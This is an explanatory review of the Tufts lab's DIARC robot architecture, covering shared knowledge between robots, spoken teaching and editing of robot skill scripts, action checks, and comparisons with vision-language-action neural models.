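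A person asks Dempster to tell Shafer to stand. The shared belief component turns the request into a goal for Dempster, tell(Dempster, Shafer, do(Shafer, stand)). When the shared action manager carries out "tell", it creates a second goal, do(Shafer, stand), and sends the command to Shafer's body. Dempster says "Certainly, I will do that right away," and Shafer stands up. Dempster doesn't need to send Shafer a message, because the same action manager controls both robots.

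Robots can also pass reports to each other this way. In a video described in *Two Bots, One Brain* (Oosterveld, Brusatin and Scheutz), a person uses Shafer to give Dempster the goal of walking forward. Dempster stops when it detects the edge of the table, and Shafer reports the failure. Oosterveld and colleagues compare the robots to conjoined twins with connected brains, and ask whether two robots that share so much are separate agents. In *Mind Readers and Mind Users*, Scheutz (2021) calls such systems "hive minds" and treats shared components as the basis for sharing knowledge.

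A robot with its own copy of a script can use it after losing contact with the other robot, but it won't automatically receive later changes. Robots that share a component always have the same information, but they must stay connected to it.

In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, by Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, the lab tested whether shared components help a team. Participants in a virtual reality room played an astronaut on a spacecraft orbiting Mars. Their main task was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover reported them. Meanwhile, tubes on the spacecraft kept breaking, and the participant had to shut off the broken ones before two virtual PR2 robots could repair them. In one condition, the robots shared their knowledge of the ship and of each other. In the second, each robot had its own copy of the same components and learned what the other was doing only if the participant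 told it.

| Average result | Shared knowledge | Separate knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged tubes repaired | 54% | 35% |
| Accuracy on the map task | 81% | 63% |
| Task duration | 689 seconds | 516 seconds |
| Time to repair a tube | 138 seconds | 160 seconds |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the difference in repair time wasn't. A longer task was a better result, because the task was shortest when the robots never repaired anything. The robots followed the same rules in both conditions, but those with shared knowledge were less likely to be in the same wing of the ship while tubes broke elsewhere.

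Gervits and colleagues analysed only 26 of their 36 participants. They excluded eight whom they judged not to have followed instructions because they spent very little time on the task or scored zero on the map. Both criteria are closely related to the outcomes being measured, so a larger study would be useful. The experiment also tested coordination rather than teaching, since nobody taught either robot a new procedure to pass on to the other.

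People may be uncomfortable with robots that coordinate silently. Scheutz and colleagues report that participants in other experiments by the lab found silent communication between robots significantly creepier than spoken communication.

### Publicity, a patent and a company

Suzannah Weiss described the Mars experiment in an article for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which the blogger Tony reposted in *Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University*. She wrote that the robots with shared knowledge helped complete the task "more quickly" and repair more tubes. They did help repair more tubes, but "more quickly" misreads the study, in which the better teams kept going for longer. Quartz described the two physical robots as essentially sharing one brain and reported that one would question a command that put the other in danger.

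In Weiss's article, Scheutz gives the example of teaching one kitchen robot to slice a cucumber. If someone later teaches another robot to make a salad, that robot will already know how to slice the cucumber. This hypothetical example shows why sharing scripts could save time. In 2014 Scheutz had made similar forecasts about factory robots that learn from one another's instructors and household robots that share the best way to load a dishwasher. The demonstrations in the lab's papers and videos are much simpler: they involve a squat, a plate, a medical kit, and Nao robots that stand or walk on command.

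The university first applied for the patent in May 2016, and the US Navy funded the work. The patent also goes further than the demonstrations by describing how a robot could generalise a lesson about picking up a medical kit. If every step concerns only the handle, the robot can store the procedure for all objects with handles, such as suitcases and mugs. This would save many lessons, but the generalisation could go wrong. In the patent's example, a person tells the robot to put its hand into the handle with the palm facing up and then lift. This suits a kit with a handle on top, but a mug has its handle on the side and might spill.

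In the patent's longest example, a robot learns a whole emergency procedure in one conversation, including what a medical emergency is and when it may pick up a medical kit. The patent presents this as an illustration of the method, not a record of an experiment.

Scheutz has also taken the technology to a company, Thinking Robots, Inc., in Boston. *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills*, a paper by Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues on correcting what a robot has learned, lists Scheutz and Oosterveld as members of the company. In *Learning Tasks and Missions from Natural Language Instructions in One Shot*, a summary written for Thinking Robots, Scheutz says the company's software can learn objects, actions, rules and goals through dialogue, without large amounts of data or expensive training.

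Weiss's article describes a company video in which a person asks for an object and two robots, a stationary arm and a mobile platform, fetch it together, each doing the part it is suited to. Scheutz expected these robots to be on the market "within a year or so", and Weiss suggests that similar robots could soon stock shelves and clean up spills in shops.

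## Why the lab keeps learned knowledge explicit, and how far it can be checked

Frasca and colleagues begin their 2021 paper on correcting learned skills with the example of a household robot that knows how to make pancakes and an owner who wants a vegan batch. The owner should be able to tell the robot to use soy milk without teaching it the whole recipe again. To do this, the robot needs a stored recipe in which it can replace one ingredient and leave the rest alone, and the lab's scripts have that form.

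Neural networks usually don't keep learned knowledge explicit. They store skills in numerical weights, and many skills share the same weights. Frasca and colleagues argue that even if an engineer knew how every weight contributed to a skill, changing a few of them might alter other skills too. They see a similar problem in reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If someone changes the robot's behaviour but not the reward, further learning may change it back. In both cases, the robot would probably have to retrain on all its skills.

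The lab sees other advantages in explicit knowledge. Scheutz says in his summary for Thinking Robots that the software can report what it does and doesn't know, explain its decisions, and accept changes from authorised users while it runs. In the 2017 paper, Scheutz and colleagues add that a robot's knowledge stays consistent as it learns, as long as the teacher's instructions are consistent.

The lab's approach differs less from neural networks than it once did. LoRA, a common training technique, adds a small set of new weights and usually leaves the original ones unchanged, so an engineer can store a new skill separately and remove it later. But the engineer can't find and change a single step of the skill in those weights.

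### Changing one step

The 2021 method treats a script as a sequence of steps, α₁; α₂; …; αₙ. A person can insert, delete or replace a step or a condition. Replacing step *k* with a new step γ gives:

α₁; …; αₖ₋₁; γ; αₖ₊₁; …; αₙ

In one demonstration, a man called Brad asked a PR2 to pass him a knife. The robot moved the knife forward and let go of it out of his reach. Brad told it to replace "move the knife forward" with "move the knife toward me", which changed one line of the script:

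| Old script for "pass" | New script for "pass" |
|---|---|
| `findObj act1 obj` | `findObj act1 obj` |
| `graspObj act1 obj` | `graspObj act1 obj` |
| `moveObj act1 obj up` | `moveObj act1 obj up` |
| `moveObj act1 obj forward` | `moveObj act1 obj toward act2` |
| `releaseObj act1 obj` | `releaseObj act1 obj` |

Here *act1* is the robot and *act2* is the recipient. Because both the recipient and the object are variables, the correction also applies to other people and other objects.

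Brad already knew the script, and his wording followed it closely. In another demonstration, he saw that the robot didn't lower its arms at the end of a squat, asked it to describe how it squatted, and then told it to add the missing step. He also taught a robot to show him a knife by saying that showing it was like passing it, but without letting go.

In the oddest case, the robot picked up a knife and then refused to hand it over. Nobody had told it that picking something up results in holding it, so as far as it knew, it wasn't holding the knife. Brad fixed this with one sentence. Correction by speech looks useful here, but the robot needed it only because its explicit knowledge left out something obvious.

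Frasca and colleagues generated 50 random scripts and made nine random changes to each. All 450 results matched the changes they had worked out by hand. This is evidence that the software edits scripts correctly, but the test didn't examine whether people will ask for the right edits.

Editing one skill can also break others that use it. If an edit changes a script's parameters, preconditions or effects, DIARC keeps the old version as well. Otherwise it overwrites the old version, so correcting a skill, unlike learning a new one, can replace existing knowledge. Frasca and colleagues describe a longer exercise made of repeated squats with the hands up. If someone corrects the squat so that the arms come down, the robot will do the longer exercise wrongly. The researchers leave this problem for future work.

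The researchers also ran an online study in which 31 people watched videos of robots making mistakes. Between 77% and 93% of participants, depending on the task, chose the right correction from a list. More than 90% said they would trust the robots more if they could modify the robots' behaviour. At least 90% wanted a robot to tell them if a change might affect its other behaviours, but the system can't yet do this reliably. The participants didn't correct a real robot, and choosing a correction from a list is easier than putting one into words.

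### Checks before, during and after an action

Explicit scripts also give the robot something to check before it acts. The 2021 paper includes this script for handing over an object, where *a1* is the giver, *a2* the recipient and *o1* the object:

| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | `holding(a1,o1)` |
| Steps | locate the recipient, move the object towards them, recipient grasps it, giver releases it |
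| Operating condition | `holding(a1,o1)` |
| Post-conditions | `not(holding(a1,o1))`, `holding(a2,o1)` |

According to the DIARC overview by Scheutz and colleagues, the action manager first checks that the action isn't forbidden and wouldn't lead to a forbidden state. It then checks that the giver is holding the object. If it has an observer for this condition, it uses the observer to check the world directly. Otherwise, it relies on what the robot already believes. It monitors the operating condition while the action runs and cancels the action if the condition fails. Afterwards, it confirms that the recipient has the object. It repeats these checks for every step of a script and reports any condition that fails.

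People can also check the script, and this one contains a mistake. Its operating condition requires the giver to hold the object throughout, but the last step is to release it, so every successful handover would break the condition as written. Nobody could find such a mistake by reading the weights of a neural network. But this one still appeared in a published example, so people can miss errors even in a script they can read.

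The checks also depend on what the robot knows about its actions. The robot that didn't know it was holding a knife would presumably have failed to apply a rule against holding knives.

*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposes a further check for situations that no specific rule covers. In its example, a robot is about to bring someone a knife in a kitchen. The robot compares its plan with three remembered situations: an attack with a baseball bat (similarity 0.4465), a surprise with a bouquet of flowers (0.4285), and a person who warns others while carrying a hot saucepan (0.2910). The closest match is the attack, which is unacceptable, so the robot adds a warning to its plan. The saucepan situation then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead.

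Anyone can follow this reasoning and see how fragile it is. If the flowers had scored slightly higher than the bat, the robot would have approached with the knife and given no warning.

*Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (Connell, 2019) assesses DIARC from outside the lab. Connell built a rival system at IBM, ALIA, which also learns from spoken advice and prohibitions. He credits DIARC with an "impressive job" of extracting an action's parameters, preconditions and effects from language. But he considers it largely limited to deliberate, planned actions, and doubts whether it could extend to reactive routines or social conventions. He was summarising the lab's publications rather than testing the system. The check for forbidden actions partly answers his doubt about conventions. His doubt about reactive routines seems stronger, since stopping when a condition fails is only a very simple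 kind of reaction.

### A robot that estimates its own chances

Because a script lists its steps, a robot can also use it to answer questions about itself. Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Can You Do This?* with a Nao robot that knew a short dance. Before the dance, a person asked whether it knew how to dance, how it would do so, and how likely it was to succeed. The robot said yes, listed seven movements and gave a probability of 0.9. When the person paused the dance partway through, the robot correctly named the previous, current and next steps. After finishing, it raised its estimate to 0.91667.

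The researchers had entered the 0.9 themselves. They don't give the formula for the update, but the new figure is what results if the starting value counts as five earlier attempts:

(5 × 0.9 + 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.91667

For a newly taught script with no record, the robot estimates the chance of success by multiplying the success probabilities of the steps. A dance with seven steps that each succeed 90% of the time would have a 48% chance of success. If a step is a new primitive action, the robot assumes a default probability of 0.5.

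The robot's account of its steps is more trustworthy than its probabilities. It reads the steps from the same script it runs, but it keeps only one success rate for each action and set of arguments, regardless of the surroundings. Frasca and colleagues point out that picking something up is harder in a cluttered place. The robot also gives the same estimate halfway through a task as at the start, even if it has already completed the hard part. Frasca and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead rehearse an action in a physics simulation, although this would require accurate models of the objects around it.

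### The argument about multiplication

The 2017 paper reports a success rate of "nearly 100%" without giving the number of attempts, and Scheutz and colleagues explain why they didn't run larger tests. The robot's grammar can produce infinitely many definitions, so nobody could test them all. They argue that testing a random sample makes no sense either, just as multiplying some numbers can't help prove a multiplication program formally correct. Trials can show only whether the program works in practice, and they provide two uncut videos to show that it does. They also distinguish learning an action from carrying it out. If a robot falls over during a squat, the fault may be in its leg control rather than in what it was taught.

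There is something to this, because putting steps that the robot already understands into a script is an exact operation.

But the robot works from sounds and images, not the exact numbers that a multiplication program receives. The speech recogniser, the parser, the detectors and the neural network that scores grasps can all make mistakes, and a proof about how definitions combine doesn't rule out any of these mistakes. If five stages each worked 95% of the time, independently of one another, the whole process would work only 77% of the time, though the actual rate can only be established by trials.

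The argument also doesn't account for mistakes by the teacher. If someone told the robot that the grey part of the knife was the handle when it was actually the blade, the robot could learn this definition without error and then grasp the knife by the blade. Anyone could read and correct the definition, but only if they thought to check it.

The lab's later work is hard to reconcile with the multiplication argument. Frasca and colleagues, who include Scheutz, say they can prove that their editing operations are correct, yet they still tested 450 random edits. That was sensible, because a programmer can make mistakes when implementing a correct method.

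### The lab's comparison with a neural network

The lab's 2026 paper *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues) reports a comparison with repeated trials, using a simulated robot arm and a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The arm has to move a tower of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

They tested π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network trained to turn camera images and a verbal command directly into robot movements. They trained it further on 300 demonstrations of the puzzle. One version received only the command to play, and another received a correct plan one step at a time.

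Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025) described the lab's own system in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*. The system learned from 50 demonstrations of moving single blocks, none of which showed a whole game. It inferred symbolic rules from them, used a planner to find the moves, and carried out each move with small neural networks.

| Result | Lab's system | π0 alone | π0 with a plan |
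|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block puzzle | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block puzzle, not in training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

More accurate movement, rather than better planning, could explain most of the lab system's lead on the three-block puzzle. The puzzle takes seven moves. If each move succeeded independently at the rate for single moves, π0 would finish 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% of games and the lab's system 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%, both close to the actual results. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to imprecise movements, and giving π0 a correct plan didn't help.

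The four-block puzzle is better evidence for explicit rules. By the same calculation, π0 should have finished about 12% of these 15-move games. It finished none, apparently because it repeated the three-block solution from its training. The lab's system could plan for the extra block.

Neither system learned from spoken instruction, though. The lab's system needed demonstrations that a person had labeled, so the comparison supports explicit rules but does not test one-shot teaching.

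The energy savings were large too, but Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* overstates one of them. According to the article, the lab's system used 5% as much energy as the neural model when running. The paper's figures are about 8% for a single move and 10% for the three-block puzzle. The article also extends the conclusion to large language models, which is a big extrapolation from one block puzzle.

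### Newer systems

π0 dates from 2024, and some of its successors do much better on long tasks. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) describes a method of reinforcement learning that raised a vision-language-action model's success on the long tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, from 17.3% to 97.6%. This result weakens any general claim that neural control is too unreliable for long tasks.

Puzzles remain harder. In *Beyond Actions* (2026), π0.5, the successor to π0, completed a two-armed Hanoi task in only 5.33% of attempts, and a new training method raised this to 29.33%.

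Other groups have found that explicit structure helps neural models. Chavan, Shi and colleagues found such models brittle in long procedures, so they added graphs of a task's steps (*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, 2026). In *NS-VLA* (2026), tracking an explicit plan raised a real robot arm's success rate from 40% to 60%, with 100 trials for each system. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a small model with a planner completed 94.5% and 90.3% of tasks in two simulated household environments, while a model almost seven times its size completed 62.5% and 26.9% without the planner.

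Energy savings may be smaller when a robot keeps its large neural model. *SkipVLA* (2026) used classical planning to replace some of the model's steps, which cut the energy for each real-world trial by an average of 29% with one model and 52% with another. These savings are useful but much smaller than the hundredfold reduction in training energy that Tufts advertised.

### Explicit knowledge alongside a neural network

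The lab has also tried to make a neural model's knowledge readable. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) connected DIARC to OpenVLA, a neural model built on a language model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts such as on(bowl, plate) from its internal activity. DIARC stored these facts as beliefs, which would let it detect contradictions, such as beliefs that a bowl was both on a plate and inside a drawer.

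Accuracy was above 90% in most of the network's layers, but Lu and colleagues trained the probes only on simulated tasks that OpenVLA had completed successfully, and a monitor matters most when something goes wrong. They also didn't balance how often each fact was true and false, so a probe could score well on a rarely true fact by nearly always predicting "false". A probe also only reads the network, so changing the belief in DIARC wouldn't change what OpenVLA had learned.

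FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University, comes closer to the kind of correction the Tufts lab wants. *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026) describes a person telling a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on the laptop, and the robot avoids a nearby phone as well. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) explains that the robot scores a possible path τ as θᵀΦ(τ), where Φ is a list of named features, such as distance from the laptop, and θ is the list of their weights. A language model uses the person's correction to add, generalize or remove a feature. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

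In seven simulated navigation tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 means the best possible path. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX significantly better than the other two systems at understanding what they meant.

The Tufts robots can take a lesson about one orange handle too literally. FLEX addresses this weakness with a language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or unusual ones. Its partial success weakens the case for avoiding large neural networks altogether. A language model can also follow a new written instruction without any change to its weights, so correcting it doesn't always require retraining.

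But FLEX keeps its features as separate, named pieces of code, and the written instruction is readable too. Neither result undermines the lab's claim that people need knowledge in this form to inspect and change one item at a time. Benchmark success rates don't measure how easily a person could find out what a robot had learned or correct a single step.
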